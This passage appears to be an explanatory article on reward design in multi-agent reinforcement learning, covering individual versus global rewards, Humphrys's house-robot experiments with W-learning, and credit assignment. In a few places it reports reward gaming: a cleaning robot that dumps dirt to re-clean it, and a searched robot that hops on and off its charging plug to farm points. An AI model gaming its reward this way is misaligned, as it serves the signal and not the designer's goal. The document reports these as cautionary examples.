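# Reward design in multi-agent reinforcement learning: individual and global reward signals

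## Agents, rewards and scores

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. Reward design means writing the rule that computes these rewards, rather than programming the behaviour directly. With several agents, the designer must also choose whether to compute a single reward for the whole group and give it to every agent, or compute a separate reward for each.

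*Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) lists vehicle fleets, drone swarms, factory robots and network routing as problems that call for many agents. The choice between individual and global rewards matters in all of them, and also within a single robot whose several jobs must share one set of wheels.

### Learning from reward

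In the single-agent case, the agent is in some state $s$ at each time step, meaning the situation as the program represents it. It takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, and ends up in a new state $s'$. For a vacuum-cleaning robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the action a move in some direction, and the reward 1 for picking up dirt and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

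The agent's goal is the total reward over time, not the next reward alone, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it counts as about 0.001 and will hardly affect what the agent does. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, discounted in this way.

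Many methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in the current state.

The standard way to learn these values is Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan published in 1992. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, fills it with arbitrary numbers, and corrects one entry after every step:

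$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha \Big( r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b) \Big)$$

The corrected entry is a weighted average of the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward received with the best value that any action $b$ offers in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the better-informed estimate. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 4, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The better-informed estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 4.6, which gives 2.26. For a single agent that observes the full state, tries every action in every state often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate, the estimates converge on the right values.

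### Several learners

When $n$ agents share an environment, they choose actions at the same time, and the next state and the rewards depend on all the actions together. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, so agents can receive different rewards for the same step. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a post from a University of Edinburgh research group, traces this model, which is older than the field, to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on "stochastic games".

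The same post points out that papers often state the learning problem as each agent maximising its own return, which is sufficient for one agent but incomplete for several. What a policy earns for one agent depends on what the other agents do, so nobody can tell whether a policy has succeeded by looking at it alone. The usual solution, from game theory, is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could raise its own expected return by switching while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for every agent, as an example below will show.

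A global reward, also called a team, joint or shared reward, is the special case in which all the reward functions are equal, $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$. The best set of policies is then the one with the highest expected return on that shared reward. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by this condition, and it is still a common starting point. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, begins with agents that each see part of the environment and all receive the same team reward. Even with a shared reward, the best joint policy can be hard to find. In Amato's account, the worst-case difficulty is essentially doubly exponential when each agent must act on its own partial view, whereas the problem can be solved in polynomial time when a single agent sees everything.

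An individual reward, which many papers call a local reward, is a signal that the designer computes for one agent, usually from that agent's own task or surroundings. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) treats routers as agents that split internet traffic across several paths to keep the busiest link in the network from filling up. The global reward is 1 minus the utilisation of the busiest link in the network, and one of the local rewards is 1 minus the utilisation of the busiest link attached to the router. The smallest network in the paper has nine links, and one of its routers is attached to three of them. If the busiest of the nine runs at 80% of capacity and the busiest of the three at 50%, that router gets 0.2 under the global reward and 0.5 under the local one for the same traffic.

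Individual rewards are the more general form. As Freed and colleagues note, a designer can always write a global reward as a set of individual rewards that happen to be identical, but cannot always go the other way. Their own method sits between the two. Each agent has its own stream of rewards, and every agent tries to maximise the expected sum of all the streams:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \gamma^t r_t^{(i)}\right]$$

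The sum is a global reward here. The separate reward streams show where the reward arose, which helps with credit assignment (working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result).

### Separate bodies and shared bodies

The word "agent" is used for two arrangements. Usually each agent has its own body, such as a router, a car or a warehouse robot, and every agent's action takes effect. In the other arrangement, several agents share one body and compete to control it. Humphrys (1997) studied this second case in *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning* as the action selection problem, in which a single creature must choose from moment to moment between conflicting goals.

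The test case in Humphrys's chapter *The House Robot problem* is a simulated robot that must put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers and return to base to recharge. It can move in eight directions or stay still, and it can take only one of these nine actions at a time. Five agents inside the robot each learn from a personal reward function, and they will often select different actions. The arbitrator is the rule or learner that decides which agent's action the robot takes.

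An arbitrator can do better by using all the agents' Q-values than by picking one agent and executing its favourite action. Humphrys observed in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that an agent's learned Q-values show how much it stands to lose if the robot does something else, but that most systems discard these numbers once they have found the top action. In Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each subagent reports a Q-value for every possible action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose a fire agent's Q-values are 5 for left and 4 for right, while a dirt agent's are 0 for left and 3 for right. The fire agent alone would choose left, but the sums are 5 for left and 7 for right, so the robot goes right and the fire agent loses only 1.

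The same mathematics describes agents with separate bodies and agents that share one body. In both cases the agents have a common environment, and each has its own reward function $R_i$ and learns a table of Q-values from its own rewards. Agents with separate bodies affect the environment through their combined actions, and their typical failure is poor coordination. In a shared body, only one agent's action is performed at a time, and the typical failure is that the wrong agent gets control. An agent that loses control can still learn. When the agents share the same set of actions, Humphrys lets all of them update their Q-values from the action the robot performed, each using its own reward.

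The number of machines doesn't reliably distinguish the arrangements. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, too many for one learner, which engineers might divide among several agents. The agents control a single plant, but their settings all take effect together, so for reward purposes they are like a team with separate bodies.

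### Rewards and scores

Agents learn from a reward, whereas people use a score to judge the finished system, and the agents may never see that score. Humphrys compared controllers for the house robot by points per 100 time steps. One of them, a hand-written program that did no learning and so was not shaped by any reward, scored 8.612.

Designers often use one formula as both the reward and the score, but the routing experiments give some reason to doubt that training on the score produces the best score. The global reward in those experiments was the score, apart from a change of sign and a constant. On the largest of the three networks, routers that learned from it ended with the busiest link at 80% of capacity on average, while routers that learned only from the links their own traffic could reach ended at 70%. The evidence is thin, since each figure comes from ten runs of which only one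 or two converged. Mao and colleagues nevertheless found that the local signals did better on convergence in all three networks, and concluded that agents can do well on a performance objective while training on a different one.

When the reward differs from the score, an agent can also earn a high reward while scoring badly. Mao and colleagues repeat a textbook example from Russell and Norvig in which a designer rewards a robot each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, but it would do badly on any sensible score, such as how clean the floor is.

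### Two robots and a common scale

The following example shows why the choice of reward signal matters. Two robots, A and B, each decide once whether to help the other or work alone. If both help, each receives 3. If only one helps, the helper receives 0 and the other receives 4. If neither helps, each receives 1. The last column of the table shows B's rewards multiplied by 10, for reasons explained later.

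| A | B | Reward to A | Reward to B | Sum | Sum with B's rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 3 | 3 | 6 | 33 |
| helps | works alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| works alone | helps | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| works alone | works alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

There is only one step, so a Q-value here is just the expected reward for an action. Let $p$ be the probability that the other robot helps. If each robot learns from its own reward, then

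$$Q(\text{help}) = 3p, \qquad Q(\text{alone}) = 4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p.$$

Working alone is better by exactly 1, whatever the other robot does. Both robots work alone, and the total is 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it is also the worst total in the table. (Game theorists know these payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma.)

Now give both robots the sum as their reward:

$$Q(\text{help}) = 6p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 2p, \qquad Q(\text{alone}) = 4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p.$$

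Helping is better by exactly 2, again whatever the other robot does, so both robots help and the total is 6. Only the reward signal has changed, since the robots and the learning method are the same as before.

The size of the gap depends on the task. If the 4 were a 2, a robot whose partner helps would do better by helping too, since 3 beats 2. Mutual help would then be stable under individual rewards, although mutual isolation would still be stable too. Individual rewards can therefore lead robots to help each other, but they don't guarantee it, which is why Freed and colleagues have each agent maximise the group total rather than its own reward.

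Adding the agents' rewards together assumes that a point for A is worth the same as a point for B, and nothing in the table establishes that. If a designer records B's rewards in a unit a tenth of the size, as if switching from dollars to dimes, they become 30, 40, 0 and 10, but in every case B still does better by working alone than by helping. Humphrys makes the same point about agents that receive one reward for a good event and a lower one otherwise. They learn the same policy whatever the two numbers are.

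The change does affect the sum, however. Its highest value is now 40, which the pair reaches when A helps and B works alone. Robots that learn from this total will settle on that outcome, in which A helps B and receives nothing.

The factor of 10 is B's strength. An agent's strength is the number that multiplies its reward, which sets how much that reward counts relative to the others. If B's strength is $w$, the total is $3 + 3w$ when both robots help, $4w$ when only A helps, and 4 when only B helps. Mutual help therefore has the highest total only when $w$ is between 1/3 and 3. Above 3, the total is highest when only A helps, and below 1/3, it is highest when only B helps. The plain sum in the table also assigns B a strength, $w = 1$.

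That choice has a good basis when, for example, both rewards are dollars that go to one owner, because each dollar is worth the same to that owner. In other cases the units have no obvious exchange rate. Freed and colleagues give the example of a factory where one robot earns reward for placing wheels on a belt, another for placing car bodies, and a third for assembling cars. Adding up these rewards requires assigning a relative value to a wheel and a finished car, and the robots' experience cannot determine that value.

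Designing such a system raises three questions. The first is whether the agents should learn from the group's reward, their own, or a mixture. The second is who or what should set the weights. A person can watch the agents' behaviour and adjust the weights, or a program can search for the settings with the best score. Mao and colleagues remarked in 2020 that researchers with several objectives were still adjusting the weights by hand. The third is whether there is a correct global reward, with a correct value of $w$, or whether each value of $w$ only expresses someone's preference.

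## A house robot that learned without a global reward

Humphrys tried both kinds of reward on the house robot described above, whose agents share one body. Some versions learned from one global reward. In others, each agent learned only from its own rewards and bid against the others for control.

### The robot and its score

The robot moves around a simulated house, a 15 by 15 grid with three entrances and two internal walls. The layout changes every 700 steps. People drop dirt as they cross from one entrance to another. Besides the jobs listed earlier, the robot has to keep out of the way of family members, and it can't tell a stranger from a family member until it gets close. Its bag holds ten pieces of dirt, and when the bag is full the robot has to return to the charging plug to empty it. A fire breaks out with probability 1/70 at each step and spreads by one square every ten steps.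 The robot puts out the fire on a square by moving onto it.

The robot senses only what is near it. It detects the direction but not the distance of the plug and of the nearest dirt, wall, person and smoke, and a few other facts, such as whether the bag is full. It has no memory of earlier steps. The readings still combine into 1.2 million states, so a single learner with nine actions would need 10.8 million Q-values.

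Humphrys wrote a global reward that adds up the following points at every step, and used the same formula to score every version of the robot.

| Event or condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot puts out a fire | +5 |
| The robot picks up dirt | +1 |
| The robot arrives at the plug | +0.1 |
| The robot gets in the way of family | −1 |
| A stranger is in the house, out of the robot's sight | −0.1 |
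| A fire is burning anywhere | −0.1 |
| The fire is large | a further −0.5 |

An earlier version of the formula gave a full point for each arrival at the plug. Humphrys's automated search for the agents' settings under that formula produced a robot that hopped on and off the plug non-stop and averaged 29.590 points per 100 steps. A robot that did nothing else would arrive at the plug 50 times in 100 steps. But it would also let fires grow, and a large fire subtracts 1.2 points every two steps, more than the one point the robot gains at the plug in that time. Humphrys cut the reward for each arrival to 0.1, so that hopping on and off earns at most 5 points per 100 steps. All the scores below use the corrected formula.

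### Two designs that used the global reward

The simplest design has one Q-learner choose every action and learn from the global reward. The robot could not visit 10.8 million combinations of state and action often enough to fill a table, so Humphrys used nine small neural networks, one for each action. The networks estimate Q-values and generalise from the states the robot has visited to similar ones. The best learner of this kind scored 6.285 points per 100 steps in a test of 20,000 steps. The hand-written program, which prioritised fires, then people, then a full bag, then dirt, scored 8.612.

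Humphrys blames the network's generalisation across states. Adjusting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so large or frequent rewards can outweigh small or rare ones. The robot then learns a crude policy that serves one or two of its goals and neglects the rest.

The other design is hierarchical Q-learning, which Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1993. Five agents first learn separate jobs: collecting dirt, reaching the plug, watching strangers, avoiding family and putting out fires. Each receives a reward of 1 when its own condition holds and 0 otherwise. Another learner, called the switch, then learns from the global reward which agent's action to take in each state. Its task is easier than the single learner's because every agent already proposes a sensible action for its own job. This robot scored 13.641.

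That is far above the hand-written program, and Humphrys concluded that good behaviour in this house doesn't follow a strict order of priorities. The robot has to make some progress on one goal while it is on the way to another. Lin's design does this, but someone still has to write a global reward, and its switch has to handle all 1.2 million states.

### Bidding for control

Humphrys noticed that much of what the switch learned was already in the agents' own Q-values. For instance, the switch learns to obey the dirt agent when dirt is in view, but the dirt agent's Q-values also show that its choice of action matters then. W-learning removes both the switch and the global reward. Each agent submits a bid, called a W-value, and the robot performs the highest bidder's action.

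A useful bid is high when the agent would lose a lot by not getting its way. The agent's top Q-value is a poor guide to this. If its Q-values for two actions are 2.50 and 2.49, both are high, but it makes almost no difference to the agent which one the robot takes. The loss also depends on the rivals, since an agent loses nothing if the winner happens to take the action it would have chosen itself. So W-learning estimates the loss from experience. Once the agents have learned their Q-values, each step goes like this:

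1. The robot observes the state $x$, and each agent $i$ picks the action $a_i$ with its highest Q-value.
2. The robot performs the action of the agent whose bid $W_i(x)$ is highest.
3. Every agent observes the new state $y$ and receives its own reward $r_i$.
4. Each losing agent moves its bid towards the difference between what it expected from its own action and what it got:

$$W_i(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(x) + \alpha\Big(Q_i(x,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\big)\Big)$$

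Suppose a losing agent expected 1 from its own action. It receives no reward, and its best Q-value in the new state is 0.5. With the discount factor of 0.6 that Humphrys used, the outcome is worth 0.3 to it, so its loss is 0.7. If its bid was 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, its new bid is 0.4.

The winner does not update its bid. If it did, it would record a loss of about zero each time, and its bid would fall until another agent overtook it, so the winner would keep changing forever. Because the winner's bid is fixed, another agent can only take the lead by bidding higher. Rewards have an upper limit, so bids do too, and each state eventually settles on one winner.

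The robot may not settle on the best agent to obey. Humphrys gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 loses 3 if the robot obeys agent 2, agent 2 loses 9 if the robot obeys agent 3, and all other losses are zero. If agent 2 starts in the lead, agent 1 bids 3 and takes over, and no agent loses anything from then on. If agent 3 starts in the lead, agent 2 bids 9 and takes over. Agent 1's bid of 3 is then too low to win, so it keeps losing 3, even though the other two would lose nothing if the robot obeyed agent 1.

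### What an agent's strength changes

For W-learning, Humphrys added three agents to Lin's five. One learned to identify people, one to head for open space, and one to keep a wall in the same direction. Extra agents add little to the work of learning in W-learning, whereas in Lin's design each one enlarges the switch's learning problem.

All eight agents have two-valued rewards. To see why the two numbers don't affect what such an agent learns to do, let the good event pay $r$ and every other step pay a lower amount $s$. Let $c_a$ be the discounted number of good events the agent expects after action $a$. The discount weights of all future steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

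$$Q(x,a) = c_a\, r + \Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - c_a\Big) s, \qquad Q(x,a) - Q(x,b) = (c_a - c_b)(r - s).$$

The better action is always the one with more good events to come. The gap $r-s$ only stretches or shrinks the differences between Q-values.

Bids are calculated from those differences, so they scale with them. An agent with rewards of 8 and 5 bids higher than an otherwise identical agent with rewards of 2 and 0, which bids higher than one with 10 and 9. Humphrys fixed the lower reward at 0 and varied the upper one, which is the agent's strength. If the fire agent's Q-values at strength 1 are 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, at strength 3 they are 2.7 and 1.5. It still picks left, but its loss when the robot goes right rises from 0.4 to 1.2.

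This makes strengths quick to adjust. Humphrys let the agents learn their Q-values once, with every strength at 1, and afterwards simply multiplied them. (With three or more reward values, multiplying them all by the same factor is still harmless, but raising just one of them can change the agent's policy.)

Only the ratios between the strengths affect which agent wins each state. If a designer multiplies all eight strengths by the same positive number, every bid scales by that factor and the winners stay the same. The designer therefore has only seven independent values to choose, and no set of strengths can be uniquely best.

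Each bid measures an agent's loss to a particular winner, so the bids can't just be multiplied when an agent's strength changes. Suppose the dirt agent loses 0.2 whenever the fire agent wins some state. Doubling the dirt agent's strength makes that loss 0.4, which may be enough for it to win. But the stranger agent, which lost nothing while the fire agent was in control, may now lose 0.5 and take over. The dirt agent's loss to the stranger agent could be any amount, including zero, so after any change of strength the agents have to compete again until the bids settle.

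### Searching for strengths

Humphrys set the strengths with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the better candidates in a population, recombines and varies them, and repeats. Each candidate was a set of eight strengths between 0 and 1, and the search ran for 30 generations with a population of 60. To evaluate a candidate, the program multiplied the stored Q-values by the candidate's strengths, let the agents relearn their bids over 50,000 steps without the global reward, then scored the robot over another 20,000 steps.

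The best set gave the dirt agent 0.93, the family and fire agents 0.67 each, the stranger agent 0.60, the identifying agent 0.54 and the open-space agent 0.41. The plug and wall agents got 0.01 each.

The robot's behaviour would be hard to guess from these numbers. Putting out a fire scores five times as much as picking up dirt, yet the dirt agent has the higher strength. The plug agent almost never wins, but the robot still reaches the plug because the open-space agent steers it towards the middle of the house, often past the plug. The identifying agent has a fair strength, but its bids are negative in seven of the eight directions in which an unidentified person can appear, which means it does better by losing, because the stranger agent approaches the person anyway. In the eighth direction, the roles are reversed and the stranger agent's bids are negative.

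That robot scored 13.446, slightly less than Lin's design, but it stored only about 1,600 numbers, while Lin's design used a switch over 1.2 million states. Three other bidding rules did better, each with the same eight agents and its own genetic search.

| Method | Agents | Learns from the global reward? | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 1 | yes | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | none | no learning | 8.612 |
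| W-learning, bids based on each agent's own senses | 8 | no | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 5 and a switch | the switch does | 13.641 |
| W-learning, bids based on the full state | 8 | no | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 8 | no | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 8 | no | 18.212 |

The lowest of the four bidding scores comes from agents that sense too little of the state to bid well. The fire agent senses only smoke, so when there is smoke in a given direction, it submits the same bid whether the dirt agent is bidding to move the robot the same way or the opposite way. Its bid is therefore an average over situations that call for quite different bids. Letting each agent base its bid on the full state removes that problem but requires neural networks, which only approximate the bids. Humphrys also trained those networks with randomly chosen winners, so an agent's bid reflected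 its average loss to all the others, including agents that would seldom win.

Negotiated W-learning avoids both problems. All eight agents choose from the same nine moves, so a losing agent can look up its loss in its own table as $Q_i(x,a_i) - Q_i(x,a_k)$, where $a_k$ is the current leader's action. At every step, the agents use these losses as bids and compare them in rounds until no loser's bid exceeds the leader's. Contests took 2.3 rounds on average. The agents don't store or learn bids, and each bid is specific to the current state.

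The surprising result in the table is for the rule that selects the agent with the highest Q-value, because that rule ignores losses. Humphrys gives an example of how it should fail. Suppose agent 1 has Q-values of 1.1 and 1 for two actions, and agent 2 has 0 and 0.9. The rule selects agent 1, so the robot takes the first action, for a total of 1.1. If the agents bid by loss instead, agent 1 bids 0.1 and agent 2 bids 0.9, so the robot takes the second action, for a total of 1.9. Raising agent 2's strength would fix the choice in this state but would do harm in any state where the roles are reversed.

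Humphrys attributes the good score to the rarity of such conflicts in this house. Almost every job amounts to moving towards or away from something. Two moves that are nearly equally good for one agent tend to be in similar directions, so they are usually similar in value for the other agent too. This explanation is plausible, but Humphrys did not test it in a second environment where compromise matters more.

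### How far the comparison goes

The three best robots in this table all had agents that never received the global reward. The experiments don't show that the choice of reward was the cause, because several other things also differed.

Lin's design had five agents and the bidding methods had eight. Humphrys used fewer agents in Lin's design to limit the size of the switch's problem, which is a real disadvantage of that design. But this choice left the hierarchical robot without the open-space agent, which helped keep the best W-learning robot wandering and took it past the plug.

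The bidding methods also got far more tuning. A population of 60 over 30 generations means up to 1,800 evaluations. At 70,000 steps each, the search for basic W-learning could use about 126 million simulated steps. A training run of the single Q-learner took 140,000 steps, replayed many times, and Humphrys then adjusted the network by hand to get the best score. The reported score for each bidding method is also the highest in its search, which tends to favour settings that happened to get easy houses.

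The search used the global reward formula to decide which strengths to keep, so the designer still had to write a global reward even though the agents learned without one. Humphrys acknowledges this and describes the search as essentially a way to find the global function again. He used it to put all the methods on one scale.

Humphrys also accepts that no arrangement of agents could beat a learner trained on the global reward if that learner had a lookup table, unlimited time, and a world in which its current readings were enough to predict what follows. Q-learning would then find the best policy for that reward. (Strictly, it would be the best policy for the discounted reward. At a discount factor of 0.6, a reward five steps away counts as about 0.08, while the score counts every step equally.) So the result applies to learning under limits, in this case with networks of ten hidden units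 in place of a table of 10.8 million entries. A larger network and more training might have narrowed the gap, but the thesis does not test this.

The comparison among the four bidding methods is much cleaner, because all four used the same agents, Q-values and size of search. Their scores still ranged from 13.446 to 18.212, which is decent evidence that the rule for settling conflicts matters a great deal, at least in this house. It is weaker evidence against global rewards. Humphrys did not regard the ranking as final, and expected the best performer to be an untested rule that chooses the action with the smallest maximum loss to any one agent.

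### Three ways to set the strengths

If nobody has written a global reward, the strengths must be set some other way. Humphrys describes three strategies, and the experiments use one of them, an automated search with an explicit score.

Another is open-ended evolution, in which a program creates many robots and their environment, rather than a score someone wrote, determines which persist. Like living things, they have to survive and reproduce, and the result may well surprise the person who set it up.

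The remaining strategy is for a person to watch the robot and raise or lower the strength of particular agents, while competition between the agents still determines the details. Humphrys intends this for a designer who would recognise good behaviour on sight but is struggling to write a formula for it. If the plug agent never seems to have any influence, for example, the designer raises its strength a little, lets the agents compete again, and repeats this until the balance looks right. After enough increases, the agent starts to win the one or two states where it has most to lose, perhaps those where the plug is right beside the robot. With further increases it wins more states, until eventually it controls the robot all the time.

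According to Humphrys, these adjustments should not need to be very precise. As one agent grows stronger, the others give up the states where they lose little and keep the ones that matter most to them, so a small increase in its strength is unlikely to ruin all of them at once. But Humphrys also expected performance to drop sharply sometimes, when an agent becomes just too weak to win a state that the robot depends on.

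Humphrys describes both adjusting strengths by eye and open-ended evolution as in some ways a search for the global reward function itself. A designer adjusting by eye can respond to things the formula leaves out, and Humphrys argued that no weighted sum of the rewards could fully express what a designer wants. However, the thesis does not test hand adjustment. Humphrys used the genetic search for every bidding method to give each equal effort, so none of the scores above measures how well hand adjustment works.

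### Adding up the Q-values

A more obvious rule than bidding is the one that the arbitrator of Russell and Zimdars follows, which takes the action with the largest sum of Q-values. Humphrys didn't test this rule on the robot, but gave two arguments against it. The first uses seven agents and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of agents 2 to 7 | 3 | 5 |
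| Total | 28 | 30 |

Action 2 has the largest total, so the robot takes it. Six agents gain 2 each and agent 1 loses 10. If the agents bid their losses instead, agent 1 bids 10 and those six bid 2 each, so the robot takes action 1.

Humphrys interprets the zero as a sign that agent 1 can't recover. If it could return to this state two steps later and collect its reward, its Q-value for action 2 would be $\gamma^2 \times 10$, or 3.6 with a discount factor of 0.6. Maximizing the sum may therefore permanently sacrifice agent 1's reward for slightly better results for the other agents. Multiplying agent 1's strength by anything over 1.2 would reverse the decision here, but it would also raise that agent's Q-values in every other state.

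Humphrys also gives a case that favours the sum. Four agents each have a favourite action worth 1 to them. Agent 4's favourite is also worth 0.99 to agents 1 and 2 and nothing to agent 3, while each of the other favourites is worth nothing to anyone else. Agent 4's action has the largest total, 2.98 against 1, but under bidding, agent 3's bid could lead the robot to an action that makes the other three lose nearly everything. Humphrys answers that agents rarely face a crisis at the same moment, so the robot can usually rescue one without serious harm to the others. How often crises coincide depends on the environment, and the thesis doesn't measure it.

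The other argument is that adding Q-values can make the robot move towards one goal after another without reaching any. An agent's Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the robot will follow that agent's policy from the next step on. When the robot switches between agents, that assumption is false, and the sum combines forecasts that can't all come true.

Suppose four agents each get a reward of 1 at their own goal, with $\gamma = 0.6$. Agent 1 can reach its goal in one move. Its Q-value is 1 for that move and 0.6 for any other, since it could still reach the goal one step later. The other three agents are further from their goals, and all prefer a different move, which is worth 0.36 to each of them, while agent 1's move is worth 0.216. Agent 1's move has a total of $1 + 3 \times 0.216 = 1.648$, and the other has a higher total of $0.6 + 3 \times 0.36 = 1.68$, so the robot passes up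 a reward it could have had immediately. If the other three then disagree about the next move, the same thing can happen to each of them as it nears its goal, and the robot may never collect any reward.

Bidding by loss avoids this. Agent 1 would bid 0.4 and the others 0.144 each, so agent 1 would get its reward. In general, an agent whose goal is $n$ steps further off bids $\gamma^n(1-\gamma)$ times its reward. The bid grows as the goal gets nearer, so the robot tends to finish what it has started.

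Russell and Zimdars kept the sum and changed how the agents learn. Their agents use an algorithm called Sarsa, which differs from Q-learning in one term. Where Q-learning uses the value of the agent's own best next action, Sarsa uses the value of the action $a'$ that the robot actually takes next:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big(r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')\big)$$

An agent that the robot keeps turning away from its goal now learns that it won't get there, and its Q-values fall. The agents' forecasts also become compatible, because they all describe the same future behaviour. Their updates add up to the ordinary Sarsa update for a single learner whose reward is the sum of theirs, so the arbitrator can add up the separate Q-values and still maximise the total reward. Russell and Zimdars report that the system reaches the globally optimal policy when the agents use Sarsa,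 and a suboptimal one when they use Q-learning.

Humphrys had considered Q-values of this kind in 1997 and found them unsatisfactory, because an agent's values would then depend on which other agents were in the robot. This dependence also makes strengths harder to change. Under W-learning, a designer who changes a strength can multiply the stored Q-values and only has to let the bids settle again. With Sarsa, a new strength can change the robot's behaviour, and every agent then has to relearn its outdated Q-values.

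Sarsa deals with the dithering, but it doesn't help agent 1 in the seven-agent table. If 28 and 30 accurately predict the reward the robot will collect, action 2 does bring in more overall. A designer who wants the largest total should then accept the loss to agent 1, but one who wants every job to get some attention would need something other than the plain sum.

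## The case for a global reward

A designer wants something from the whole group, such as fast network traffic or a clean house, and usually doesn't care how well any one agent does. Advocates of global rewards therefore argue that the group's result should define the reward, and that each agent's learning signal should be derived from that result. Even in Humphrys's best robots, whose agents never received a global reward, the search that tuned them still needed one to select their settings.

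Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, set out this position for large systems with little or no central control. They start from a formula that scores the behaviour of the whole system, and ask which individual rewards would produce a high score if each agent pursued its own. Economists mostly study the reverse problem of what happens when people pursue goals that are already fixed. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a designer of artificial agents has more freedom than a government, because anti-trust law can only add incentives to what people already want, whereas the designer chooses all of the agents' goals.

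The strongest argument for a global reward is that no agent can gain by lowering the group's result. Under individual rewards, the two robots in the earlier example worked alone when they could have helped each other, and they got the worst total available. The main difficulty is that an agent may not be able to tell what it did to earn the reward.

### Who earned the reward?

In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer distinguish two kinds of credit assignment. Temporal credit assignment is working out which of many moves helped win a game of checkers, for example, while structural credit assignment is working out which players helped a football team win. The structural kind is mainly a problem for agents with separate bodies, because when agents share one robot body, it's clear whose action the robot performed.

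When there are many agents, a global reward is a noisy signal of each agent's own effect. Suppose one agent's better choice adds 1 point to the global reward, while the contributions of 100 other agents each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The others' total contribution then has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the agent needs many trials to detect its own effect. The problem gets worse as the group grows.

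A global reward can also teach an agent to do nothing while others earn its reward, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. Suppose two robots each receive a reward of 1 whenever a box arrives. Robot B delivers the box 90% of the time on its own, while robot A is a beginner. A receives 0.9 on average if it stays parked, but only 0.7 if it tries to help, because it gets in B's way. A therefore learns to stay parked and never gets the practice that would make it useful.

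Misplaced credit is part of the problem. A is rewarded for B's deliveries, so a learning rule that reinforces whatever came before a reward will reinforce A's parking. But A's early attempts also actually lower the group's result. Better credit assignment can stop A from being rewarded for B's work, but any signal that tracks the group's result will still penalise those attempts.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk of free-riding in pairs of language models. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. In some pairings, the Solver did better on a set of mathematics problems when it worked alone, but a shared reward would still give the Thinker full credit for every correct answer.

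### Two requirements for an agent's signal

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to derive a separate signal for each agent from the global reward $G$. They want each signal to meet two requirements.

The signal should rise only when the global reward rises, as long as the other agents don't change what they do. Wolpert and Tumer call such a signal "factored". If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are two actions open to agent $i$, and $a_{-i}$ stands for what everyone else does, then the signal $g_i$ is factored when

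$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) > G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

The signal should also depend mostly on the agent's own actions. Wolpert and Tumer call this "learnability", which is roughly the signal's sensitivity to the agent's own actions divided by its sensitivity to the other agents' actions.

The global reward is factored, but it has poor learnability in a large group. A reward based only on the agent's own actions has perfect learnability, but may not be factored. In general, no signal can satisfy both requirements perfectly. Suppose two agents each choose a number, and the global reward is the product of the two. Agent 1 should choose a higher number if agent 2's number is positive and a lower one if it is negative. A signal that depends only on agent 1's number can't favor the right choice in both cases.

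Perfectly factored signals can bring a group to a Nash equilibrium, but two agents might still be able to improve the result by acting together. For example, if a door opens only when two robots push it, a robot that goes there alone adds nothing to the global reward, so no factored signal will reward it for going first.

### The difference reward

To build a signal that is factored and easier to learn from, start with the global reward and subtract some amount $b$ that doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does:

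$$g_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - b(a_{-i}).$$

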